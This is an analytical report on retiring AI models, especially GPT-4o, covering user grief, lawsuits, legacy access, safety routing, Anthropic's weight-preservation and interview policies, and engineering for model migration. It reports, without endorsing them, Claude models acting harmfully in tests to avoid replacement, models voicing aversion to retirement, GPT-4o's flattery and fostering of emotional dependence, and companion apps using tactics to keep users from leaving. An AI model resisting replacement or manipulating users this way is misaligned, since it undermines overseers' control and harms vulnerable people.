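The people most upset by losing a companion may also be the most at risk from keeping it. Someone who talks to GPT-4o for hours every night has more to lose when it is retired, but has also had more chances to receive dangerous advice. If that person has a crisis after the removal, their grief is evidence that the model mattered to them, but not that they would have been safer keeping it.

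A fair comparison would randomly choose which users lose a model and when. De Freitas and colleagues randomized imaginary updates, but no study has done this with a real companion. The available evidence also covers different outcomes over different periods. Do and colleagues counted worrying posts for two weeks after a change, while the lawsuits concern individual deaths, possibly after months of use. Deaths are too rare for a study of a few hundred users to detect a real difference.

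Unless a provider intends to run a companion model forever, keeping it only postpones the loss, and some users may be more attached by then. Delay makes sense if people use the time to prepare. If they don't, the loss is no easier, and a flawed model has had longer to do damage.

Removing a companion may not end the risk. Most of Banks's participants tried to rebuild their companions on other platforms, which may have been less safe than the original. GPT-4o users who stayed with ChatGPT moved to newer models, which Keeman and Keeman's tests suggest may be better at recognizing a crisis. Those who turned to an imitation of GPT-4o may have gained no protection.

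Users may feel they are losing their companion even when the model stays the same. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found people complaining that a companion's personality had drifted although the model version had not changed.

### Does a gentler ending help?

Companies rarely plan these endings. The company gave users practical help, such as a way to export their chats or move to another service, in only 8 of Do and colleagues' 30 cases. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that a therapist, by contrast, normally plans the last sessions with a client so that they can review progress and prepare for what comes next.

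Researchers have tested a few ways of easing the loss, mostly indirectly.

| Measure | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | An experiment with short AI conversations, and the comparison of 19 disruptions | Less sense of loss in the experiment, but no clear immediate difference on Reddit |
| Option to return to the old version | The imaginary update described above | Less mourning |
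| Practical help of any kind | The comparison of 19 disruptions | Smaller immediate rise in loneliness and depression |
| A chance to say goodbye | Soulmate users' own accounts | No comparison group |
| Transfer of a persona | Users' own accounts | Some felt it worked, others kept trying and failing |
| Crisis support | Not tested separately | Unknown |

The most encouraging result is for practical help. After a disruption, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49% more without such help than with it. But "help" could mean anything from a refund to a mental-health hotline, so the result doesn't show which kind worked. Companies that offer help may also handle the rest of the change better.

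Letting people export chats or move a persona elsewhere can keep them from moving on, even if it seems kind. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzes about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI relationships. People who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to repair it. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a chatbot, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. People who accepted the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

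This seems to contradict De Freitas and colleagues' finding that an option to go back reduces mourning. Both results could hold if people are comforted by being able to go back but not by merely hoping to. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, users got back the model they wanted, but they may also have learned that a retirement could be undone. That could have made losing it again in February harder to accept, though nobody has tested this.

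Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who had ended the relationship themselves had more closure. This may be partly because people leave when they are ready. Still, a provider could let users choose their last day within a fixed period, which would cost little and give users some control.

China may offer a better test. Rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Sixth Tone reports that two of the country's chatbots dropped their companion features that day. Alibaba's Qwen ended them immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Some Doubao users doubted that their characters would be the same after the move. Comparing the two apps' users would reveal more about the effects of notice and transfer than most existing studies, because the law and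 the date were the same for both, provided the groups were otherwise similar.

A gentle ending is harder to arrange when the model is dangerous. If a model responds badly to suicidal users, a long farewell conversation with it is a bad idea. Without keeping the model running, the provider could still offer a farewell written by people, an export of old chats and a direct route to human help.

### Adults' choices and vulnerable users

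The best argument for letting adults keep a companion is that they know their own lives. Most attached users are not in crisis, and some have found comfort that nobody else was offering. UX Magazine's *Grieving the mirror* argues that grief over losing an AI can be a rational response to losing something useful. We let adults drink, climb mountains and stay in unhappy marriages, all of which can do more damage than a warm chatbot. If a company ends a relationship that it encouraged and profited from, many people are sure to lose something so that a few might avoid harm. The company also has its own reasons to retire old models, so users have reason to be suspicious when it says the removal is for their own good.

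The case for protection is that some of these choices are less free than they look. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that researchers studying six popular platforms were surprised by the variety of tactics used to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. A chatbot also never moves away or loses interest, so the relationship has no natural end. Providers can't reliably tell which users are children or close to a crisis, and a warning is little use to someone who is losing touch with reality. Keeping a companion available could contribute to a user's death, which is a worse harm than grief that usually eases. On this view, a provider can be right to retire a companion that most users enjoy safely, just as a carmaker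 recalls a car with faulty brakes even if most owners love it and have never had an accident.

The weight given to each argument should depend on why the model is being removed. If a company retires a model to save money, protecting users is a poor excuse for refusing them time and help. If the model has a serious flaw that users can't see, they haven't truly agreed to the risk, so respect for their choices is a much weaker reason to keep it running. Most users would probably want to know about the flaw before deciding whether to keep using the model.

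I would put more weight on preventing deaths than on preventing grief, but that justifies removing a model only if removing it prevents deaths, which nobody has shown. Results from Do and colleagues suggest that losing a companion may itself push some users toward a crisis. A provider that withdraws one for safety reasons should therefore have crisis support ready that day, when the people it is trying to protect may need it most.

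## What can a provider offer short of full retirement?

A provider can keep an old model running for fewer people, charge more for it, or send some of its users' messages to a different model. It can also try to make a new model respond in the old one's style. Companies have mostly used these options to soften routine retirements, but the options are riskier when the model is flawed, because people who keep using it are usually still exposed to the flaw.

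| Option | Example | Who keeps the old model | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy access in an app | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 to February 2026 | Paying subscribers | None beyond the subscription |
| Exception for one type of plan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | Individuals on annual plans | None announced |
| Access by request | Claude Opus 3 in Anthropic's API | Approved applicants | None announced |
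| Higher price before the end date | Claude Opus 4.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Existing customers who keep using it | Set by Anthropic |
| Dedicated capacity after the end date | OpenAI's API | Companies that reach a deal with OpenAI | Not published |

### Legacy access for subscribers and organizations

Legacy access lets some users keep choosing a model that is no longer the default. For example, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for ChatGPT subscribers in August 2025. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra, but free users had to subscribe to use it again.

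OpenAI has since set time limits on this kind of access. When it changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one, GPT-5.3 Instant, for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The next month, a user wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice* that the model had vanished from the menu two months before a shutdown date in the company's developer documentation. The user accepted that old models could not stay forever but asked for a warning, "even if it is just 24 hours".

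Subscribers still object when a provider retires a model. Blake (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, that some called the loss of that model "painful" and thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse.

In companies and universities, users see older models only if an administrator turns on a setting. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes this access as temporary and subject to usage limits. In February 2026, OpenAI let Enterprise customers keep GPT-5 for only six days after most subscribers lost it. One version of the help page still listed GPT-4o as available below a notice that it had left ChatGPT. OpenAI now tells administrators to rely on the list of models in their own settings.

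Legacy access sharply reduces the number of people using a flawed model, and the provider can end that access at any time. But those who keep using the model get the same answers as before. An organization at least has an administrator who can read a warning and switch the model off for everyone, while an individual subscriber has to judge the risk alone.

### GitHub Copilot's exception for annual subscribers

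GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that offers models from several developers. GitHub scheduled six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for removal on September 1, 2026, but let individual subscribers on annual plans keep Sonnet 4.6 "so they retain a Sonnet offering". This explanation suggests that their plans did not include Sonnet 5, the recommended replacement.

GitHub based this exception on what people had bought rather than how hard they would find it to switch. Businesses may have had more testing to do, but they got no extra time. If Sonnet 4.6 had been flawed, the subscribers who kept it would have been no better prepared to handle the flaw than anyone else. A refund or a free upgrade would have treated those subscribers fairly without keeping the model.

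### Access by request and paid extensions

A provider can require people to apply for access to an old model and explain why they want it. It can then turn down risky uses, and it knows whom to contact if it finds a problem later. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 3 this way in its API but intends to approve requests "liberally", so it probably turns down few people. If a model is flawed, a provider could approve only researchers studying the flaw and customers who would face a greater danger without the model.

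AWS calls the last part of an older Bedrock model's notice period "public extended access." The developer can raise the price during this phase. The name is misleading because the end date doesn't move. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, entered this phase on October 8, 2026 and will leave Bedrock on January 8, 2027. AWS promises customers at least three months before the phase begins, but its schedule shows several older Claude models entering it on the first day of their notice period in some regions.

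Raising a model's price encourages customers to leave, and those who can switch easily will probably go first. The rest may include a hospital that is still testing a replacement and a company that hasn't noticed the increase. Price is a poor way to limit the use of a dangerous model because it doesn't depend on how risky each customer's use is. A higher price also gives the developer a reason to keep selling the model.

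OpenAI's dedicated capacity lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI says this is possible "in some cases" and directs customers to its sales team. The arrangement makes most sense for a company that uses the model heavily or has expensive approvals. For example, a medical device maker that needed six months to revalidate its product could use it to avoid an outage. OpenAI would know who still had the model and could warn them quickly of a problem, but these customers would be among the least able to stop using it immediately.

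### Sending sensitive messages to another model

A provider can also keep a model available but have another model answer some messages. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon use a reasoning model to respond when it detected signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models followed its safety rules more consistently. The change affected people using GPT-5's automatic mode or any model without reasoning (OpenAI, 2025), including GPT-4o.

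Users noticed the switching before OpenAI explained how it worked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement late that month that the company had begun testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that these topics covered far more than the acute distress in the original plan. OpenAI later added a "Used GPT-5" note under some of these replies, according to help text quoted in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*.

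Many subscribers felt they had lost GPT-4o even though OpenAI had not removed it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one who complained of "a model picker that's now basically UI theater". Another, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, objected that they were paying for GPT-4o but could not lock a chat to it. Their complaints were reasonable, because the router replaced GPT-4o in emotional conversations, which were the main reason some people valued it. OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by announcing the router's wider scope beforehand and labeling every switched reply from the start.

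The safety case for switching is fairly good. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mental health clinicians compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in deliberately difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide, 42% fewer when users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems. However, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI was testing its own product. The comparison also used GPT-5's chat model, not the reasoning model OpenAI had first planned to use for these messages.

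A newer model is not necessarily safer to switch to. In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with only 27% for the August 2025 version.

Switching also depends on detecting the right messages, which is hard when they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. For every million messages, it would switch 450 correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. OpenAI's real error rates are unknown, and its router also looked for other emotional topics, so a smaller share of its switches may have been mistakes. But even an accurate detector could interrupt many people who were writing fiction or talking about an ordinary bad day.

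This method works only for flaws tied to a recognizable topic. A model that praises bad business plans or writes insecure code does its damage in conversations that look normal, so the provider would have to switch nearly all of them.

Gizmodo reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped sending sensitive questions to reasoning models, partly because it thought GPT-5.2 Instant could now handle them. The change was part of an effort to cut costs.

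### Copying the old model's style

OpenAI used the tone settings in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to try to preserve what people liked about GPT-4o without keeping the model. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interprets this as an attempt to replace "model-hopping with preference controls".

These settings probably work by changing the model's instructions rather than its weights. OpenAI said it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in January 2026 by updating the "system prompt", the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One model can then serve people with different tastes, which is much cheaper than running several. This is also safer if the old model is flawed, because the provider can switch it off completely.

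Many of GPT-4o's admirers did not accept the substitute. "Every model can say, 'I love you.' But most are just saying it," one wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Tone may be the easy part to copy, since GPT-4o and two later models scored about the same for empathy when Keeman and Keeman told them to be warm. But Fortune reports that users also blamed GPT-5.2's added safeguards, which were meant to spot possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. A warmth setting could not restore that part of the experience unless OpenAI also weakened the safeguards.

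Nobody seems to have published a blind test of whether GPT-4o's users could tell the old model from a carefully adjusted new one. Whatever the result, some users would still have objected to losing the original.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

In November 2025, Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retiring a model, even when its successor is better. Some users value the particular model's character, and researchers lose the chance to study the model. In tests, some Claude models behaved harmfully to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the four.

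Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, and although it gives users no access, it would let Anthropic bring a model back or examine it later.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model when it is deprecated. The company asks the model about its development and use, records any preferences it expresses about future models, and stores the transcript with the company's analysis. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences.

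Anthropic first interviewed a model about its retirement with Claude Sonnet 3.6, a common name for the second version of Sonnet 3.5. The model was mostly neutral about being retired but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for users changing models. The page was a sensible idea, though the GPT-4o protests three months earlier had already given the company reason to create one.

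### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to every paying subscriber of its chat app and, by request, in the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose it because researchers found it interesting and many users loved its playful, philosophical character. Anthropic also considered it the company's most aligned model at its release in March 2024, meaning its behavior was closest to what the company intended.

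In its interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with retirement and wanted to keep sharing its thoughts. Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review each essay and can refuse to publish it, but they do not edit it. Anthropic admits that interviews are an imperfect guide to a model's preferences, since its answers may depend on the setting and how much it trusts the company.

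So far, Opus 3 looks more like an exception than the start of a general policy. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models and has retired seven more since then. It says only that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

### Critics on both sides

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that Anthropic's four reasons make a considerable case for preserving model weights, but he has two objections. First, people should never have to adopt a policy because they fear how an AI will react to the alternative. If a model is that dangerous, its developer should not have released it. Second, Anthropic might discover after release that a model can help people build biological weapons. Keeping its weights could then be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI might copy them out of the company.

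The second, more practical objection is that Anthropic's promise has no exception for dangerous models. It probably should have one. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested storing such a model offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study it for a limited time before deleting it. That would preserve the evidence of what went wrong while removing most of the risk of theft.

The first objection is less convincing when the policy costs almost nothing. Anthropic also trains its models to respond better to replacement, so it isn't relying on preservation alone. But Haggstrom's warning matters if the concessions grow. A company should not delay withdrawing a dangerous model for fear of upsetting it.

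Others think Anthropic treats its models too much like people. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* argues that the company encourages vulnerable users to believe a chatbot is conscious when it talks about a model's preferences and publishes a newsletter in the model's name. The article calls this gambling with people's mental health for publicity. Nobody has measured whether the newsletter had that effect, but the concern is reasonable because some users already grieve for retired models as they would for a person.

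Anima Labs, a research group that studies language models, thinks Anthropic has done too little. In *On Deprecations* (2025), its founders, Tessera and Janus, argue that companies should avoid retiring models because retirement is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Preserving a retired model's weights answers part of this argument, but its users and outside researchers still lose access to it.

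In the unfinished essay *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models often express strong aversion to being retired, while newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. That is possible, but Anthropic could also have trained them to be calmer without harming them. If both distress and calm count as signs of mistreatment, interviews with the models cannot show which explanation is right.

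### Does limited access leave the model with the people most at risk?

When a provider limits a flawed model to people who ask or pay for it, far fewer people use it. But those who still do may be the most attached to it, and so perhaps the most exposed to a flaw such as encouraging emotional dependence. The harm could then fall much more slowly than the number of users.

Suppose a million people use a model and 1,500 of them are strongly attached to it. That is 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who OpenAI estimates show signs of heightened attachment. The provider then limits access to 20,000 people, including half of the attached group.

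| | Open access | Limited access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 98% fewer |
| Strongly attached users | 1,500 | 750 | 50% fewer |
| Attached users as a share of the total | 0.15% | 3.75% | 25 times higher |

If the flaw harms only attached users, limited access cuts the number at risk by half, not by 98%. If all 1,500 of those users keep the model, limited access protects none of them. It could still be worthwhile, because in this example it never puts more people at risk than open access does. But a provider that reported only the 98% drop would exaggerate the benefit.

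The evidence that attached users stay longest is indirect. Role-play use declined slowly in Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data, which fits the argument but doesn't show which users were attached. A paywall could also have the opposite effect by keeping out some vulnerable people who can't afford a subscription.

For a flaw like GPT-4o's, the provider could combine limited access with switching, so that people who keep the old model get another model's answers in a crisis. OpenAI did this in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI could check its own records to see whether people who stayed with GPT-4o showed signs of emotional reliance more often than other users.

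## How can systems be built so that the model can be replaced?

A team can do much of the work of replacing a model before anyone announces its retirement. Tursio, the search company that had to change models twice, took a couple of months for its first migration but later cut that to a couple of weeks, according to Tripathi and colleagues. By then it had a set of tests that any new model had to pass. Preparation matters even more if a provider suddenly withdraws a flawed model, because a customer with a tested alternative can switch the same day.

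### Finding every use of the model

Making a model replaceable starts with listing every place where the company uses one. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, recommends recording each application's importance, exact model version, model retirement date, fallback and the person responsible for it. Naming that person may matter most, because a provider's warning email can go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left, as Kim points out. Kim also found developers who learned of a retirement from an error message.

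The list should include prompts as well as models. In an example from *AI Assurance* (2026), a user's question goes through five steps: checking it for safety, working out what the user wants, rewriting the query, answering it and formatting the answer. Each step has its own prompt, and the team has to retest all five when the model changes. If each step failed independently 1% of the time, almost 5% of questions would run into at least one failure.

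Kim also suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a company's code with the providers' retirement dates and blocks new software releases as a deadline approaches. Such checks usually run only when someone changes the code, so an application that nobody has changed for a year needs a check that runs on a schedule.

### Putting a layer between the application and the model

An abstraction layer is code that handles all of an application's requests to models. When the application requests a summary, for example, the layer adds the right prompt, puts the request in the format the provider requires, and returns the answer in a standard form. To change models, the team edits the layer's settings without changing the rest of the application. A gateway does a similar job as a separate service that several applications can share.

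AWS's Converse interface makes it easier to replace one Bedrock model with another because it uses the same request format for every Bedrock model that supports conversation, as Barking Iguana's *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock* explains. Settings specific to one model still need separate handling.

The team should store a separate prompt for each model. Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles* advises customers to lock each model version together with the prompt and settings they tested it with. Otherwise, a team that sends some of its traffic to a new model could accidentally pair that model with the old prompt, a combination nobody has tested. Keeping the prompts outside the provider's systems is also safer. When OpenAI ended its prompt storage service, it told customers to move the prompts into their own code.

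A layer standardizes how an application calls a model, but not how the model behaves. A layer would have let Verint's requests reach the two OpenAI models that Verint rejected, but the XML they returned would have been just as unreliable. A layer can even hide a change. If the new model doesn't support a temperature setting, the layer can delete the setting so that the request succeeds, but the answers may vary more than the application was designed for.

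There is little evidence that layers make migrations easier. Only 3% of the migrations Kim found were in code that already had a layer. In the uncorrected data, 70% of those migrations came after the shutdown date, compared with 72% for code without a layer. Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, but the median migration added 20 lines with a layer and 8 without one. Applications with layers are probably larger, so this comparison is weak evidence either way. Kim's method also misses the biggest successes, because when a team can switch models by changing a setting on its server, the switch doesn't appear in its public code.

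### How many test cases are enough?

A regression test set is a saved collection of requests with known good answers, which a team runs on every candidate model. Tursio's set has 110 questions from hundreds of customers' real workloads, sorted into easy, moderate and hard. The hard ones include questions that models failed after earlier model changes. When a new model fails a question, Tursio's engineers rewrite the relevant prompt and rerun the set until the model passes every question.

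A new model can pass every test case and still fail on many real requests. Suppose it fails on 1% of them. The chance that it passes 300 randomly chosen cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a worse model would be even less likely to pass them all. So after 300 passes, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. When a model passes every case, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

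| Cases passed with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true number of failures could be far lower, but the test can't show that. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of real requests and that the engineers didn't adjust the prompt until those same cases passed. Neither assumption holds for Tursio's final score, so it is good for checking known problems but is a poor estimate of the failure rate on new questions.

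A random sample will probably miss rare, dangerous requests. If one message in 10,000 comes from someone in a medical emergency, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. A team therefore needs a second set of messages, chosen to include these cases.

Verint also used another model to grade the answers, and its staff checked a sample of the grades. Casey and colleagues estimate that their best grader accepted about 37% of wrong answers to Verint's own questions, although with so few examples the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 58%. A grader that lenient would raise the upper limit on the error rate after 300 passes from 1% to about 1.6%, even if people rechecked every answer it rejected. Verint corrected statistically for the grader's mistakes, which widened the margins of error but made the comparison between models fairer.

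Each case also needs several runs. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open-weight models in which single runs missed 42% of the cases that had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

### Copied traffic, a gradual switch and a fallback

After running the saved tests, the team can send the new model copies of real requests while users continue to see the old model's answers. This turns up requests that nobody thought to put in the test set. Most copied requests have no answer key, but software can check the format and speed of every reply, and people can read a sample of the cases where the two models disagree. The team must stop the new model from acting on the copied requests, or a customer might get the same refund twice. If the new model comes from another company, the team also needs permission to send customers' data to that company.

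Next, the team lets the new model answer a small share of users. In a hypothetical example from Barking Iguana, the new model gets 5% of traffic at first, 25% after a few days and then all of it. At a million requests a month, a 1% failure rate would mean about 17 failures a day in the first stage, compared with 330 after a full switch.

This stage can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) describes a fictional Microsoft example in which a retailer finds its new model too slow for live product pages. The retailer moves those pages back to GPT-4o mini and uses the new model only for text it prepares in advance. This compromise is sensible, but it works only until the old model is retired.

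To switch back, the team needs a fallback model that still works. For Bedrock, Barking Iguana recommends sending the old model an occasional test request so that AWS's 15-day inactivity rule doesn't cut off access.

A team can't fall back on the old model once its provider has withdrawn it for a flaw. The team then needs a different model with its own tested prompts, preferably from another developer, because two models from one company may share training data and methods, and therefore the flaw. Few teams seem to prepare this way. Among the migrations in Kim's data that named a new model, 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Even a tested fallback could become slow or unavailable if thousands of other customers switched to it on the same day. For important tasks, the last resort should be a process that needs no model, such as passing the question to a person.

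### Migration tools from OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft

Developers can use one command to have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, move a project to a newer model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* describes one such upgrade, in which the agent lists where the project uses models, changes the model name and edits only the prompts that depend on it. If the upgrade needs broader changes to the code, the agent marks it as blocked and leaves it to people.

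A release later, OpenAI recommended a more thorough approach, telling developers to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for" and to start from a fresh baseline (guide quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI also advises customers to run typical requests on the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. It now directs them to a tool called Promptfoo for these tests instead of its own Evals.

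One of AWS's two tools for moving to a new model, announced in *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026), rewrites prompts and compares the results on up to five models. The customer supplies sample requests and a way to score the answers, and the tool keeps revising the prompt to raise the score. Customers should test the revised prompt on requests that weren't in the sample. When Verint tried an older Bedrock optimizer, the new prompt lowered the share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points on a public test set and made no clear difference on Verint's own questions.

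The second tool, which AWS (2026) launched in June, plans a move from another provider to Bedrock. According to AWS, it scans the customer's code, asks about priorities, matches each model with one on Bedrock, estimates the cost and writes a plan. It warns the customer if a feature has no equivalent. It also leaves out models within 90 days of their end date, but a customer who follows its advice could still have to move again in little more than three months. The tool can't account for end dates that AWS hasn't set yet, and some newer Bedrock models get only 45 days' notice.

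Microsoft's tool is a chat assistant that finds outdated models, helps compare replacements, switches an agent to the new model and can undo the change, according to the company's *Upgrade or switch models with Ask AI (preview)*. Conversations already under way stay on the old model, so users don't notice a change partway through. Microsoft doesn't recommend this preview version for live products, and customers must supply their own test questions and expected answers. The AI Wire notes that Microsoft's separate Prompt Optimizer rewrites instructions but doesn't adjust tool definitions or output formats. Both were common causes of trouble in earlier migrations.

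All three companies' tools move customers to models that the company itself sells, so they are less help to a customer who wants to leave. The tools still save time. *AWS Generative AI Model Agility Solution*, an AWS guide reposted by HKU SPACE, gives AWS's own estimate that a migration with its framework takes two days to two weeks. A process that needs regulatory approval would take much longer.

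### What to ask for in a contract

Good engineering makes switching models faster, but the provider still decides when customers have to switch. A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate over notice, named versions, a transition period, the right to leave and the cost of retesting.

| Term | What a customer could ask for | What standard terms and policies offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A minimum the provider cannot shorten later | Six months at OpenAI and 60 days at Anthropic, under policies they can change |
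| Named version | Fixed weights, and a warning before related software changes | Fixed snapshots, but no general promise that the surrounding software will stay the same |
| Transition period | Both models available for as long as testing takes | At Microsoft, about 90 days, or 30 for reserved capacity, with no extensions |
| Exit | A refund of unused commitments if the model is withdrawn | On Bedrock, no early cancellation of capacity reserved for a fixed term |
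| Retesting | Free use of the replacement during tests, or a share of the cost | No such offer in OpenAI's or Microsoft's retirement policies |

AWS's general terms protect customers less than its published schedule does. The clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *AWS Right to Modify or Discontinue Model Availability* lets AWS discontinue any Bedrock model "at any time with notice" and sets no minimum notice period. A customer that relies on AWS's usual six months' notice should try to get that period written into its own contract.

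Longer notice seems to help developers migrate on time. Kim estimates that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60%. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would end its Assistants API, only 13% of migrations came after the shutdown. But the API was a whole interface, which developers had to plan to replace. Ordinary models had about six months' notice, and most migrations from them in Kim's data were still late. Even with longer notice, a company that has never tested a second model may postpone the work.

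The notice clause should still have a safety exception, but customers could ask the provider to tell them when it uses the exception, describe the flaw and offer an alternative immediately. A company that builds a model into its own product also needs its customer terms to match its provider's. If it promises customers a year of unchanged service while its provider promises 60 days, it has to make up the difference itself.

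The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, helps customers switch cloud providers, but it doesn't require a provider to keep an old model or give longer notice before retiring it. Its switching rules cover "data processing services", which probably include hosted models, although the law doesn't mention model APIs by name. Customers can start a switch with no more than two months' notice and take their data with them, and from January 12, 2027 providers can't charge for the switch. The data should include a customer's stored prompts and records of its requests, but not the provider's model weights. It is unclear whether a customer could demand its own fine-tuned copy of a model.

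### Which measures are worth the cost?

Keeping two models ready is expensive, mainly because people have to check the answers. If someone needs five minutes to judge each answer, 300 cases take 25 hours. Checking two models every three months would take 200 hours a year for one application. Copying traffic also costs money, but if both models cost the same, copying 5% of requests adds only about 5% to the bill during the trial.

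A shared interface can also keep a team from using a model's best features. AWS says Bedrock has no direct equivalent to OpenAI's live voice interface, the Assistants API's saved conversations or the DALL·E image generator. A team that uses only what every provider offers can switch easily but may build a worse product. It could instead use provider-specific features where they clearly help and keep that code separate, so that it knows what it would have to rewrite.

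For a small internal tool, a list of models, a model name stored in one settings file and a few dozen tests are probably enough. They take little time and deal with the most common problem in Kim's study, a model name buried in code that nobody was watching. A second provider makes sense where an outage would hurt people or stop the business.

These measures do much less for people who are attached to a model. A company can write down what its software needs and check whether another model provides it. Exported chats and a warmer style setting roughly correspond to saved prompts and a settings file, but neither restored the model that GPT-4o's users wanted.

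## What do these cases show about the cost of pulling a flawed model?

GPT-4o is the best-known case of a company removing a model that many people wanted to keep. OpenAI restored it to subscribers within days in August 2025, then removed it from ChatGPT again 190 days after the first attempt. Users who depend on a model may therefore be able to block its withdrawal, or perhaps only delay it. The case may also be a poor guide to emergencies, because OpenAI never said it was removing GPT-4o to stop an acute danger.

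### Did users block the removal or delay it?

Users got the August removal reversed only for paying customers. Free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience, lost GPT-4o on August 7 and never got it back. In February, posting under #keep4o reached its highest level, but OpenAI still kept to its planned removal date. Users' dependence made the removal unpopular but not technically difficult, since OpenAI ran every copy in the app. In August, OpenAI had little reason to put up with complaints, because it had mainly wanted a simpler menu. A company that believed its model was killing people would have had a much stronger reason to ignore them.

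The delay was 190 days for most subscribers, and business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs for another 49 days. Users weren't responsible for all of that time, because OpenAI could have chosen an earlier date. It had promised to watch how much people used the model and to give plenty of notice before removing it, but not to keep it for any set period.

The delay may have done harm. Plaintiffs filed the seven lawsuits over GPT-4o on the 91st day of the delay. According to Fortune (2025), their claims include involuntary manslaughter, and they allege that ChatGPT drove people with no earlier mental health problems to delusions and suicide. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 99 days.

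A later suit concerns Austin Gordon, who died around the end of October 2025, when subscribers could use GPT-4o again. 404 Media reports that in February 2024, before GPT-4o came out, he told ChatGPT he loved it and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025 it was replying, "I love you too." If GPT-4o contributed to his death, restoring the model did far more harm than making the menu confusing.

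The most convincing of the three lessons is that the GPT-4o case is a poor guide to emergencies. OpenAI knew the model had a flaw but treated it as a problem it could manage while the model stayed in use. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that on August 26, 2025, two weeks after fully restoring GPT-4o, the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over it. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o, it cited better successors and low use.

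OpenAI acted more urgently in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter people. It began undoing the update three days after releasing it. This withdrawal was unusually easy, though, because users had hardly had time to get used to the new version and OpenAI could give them back the one they already knew.

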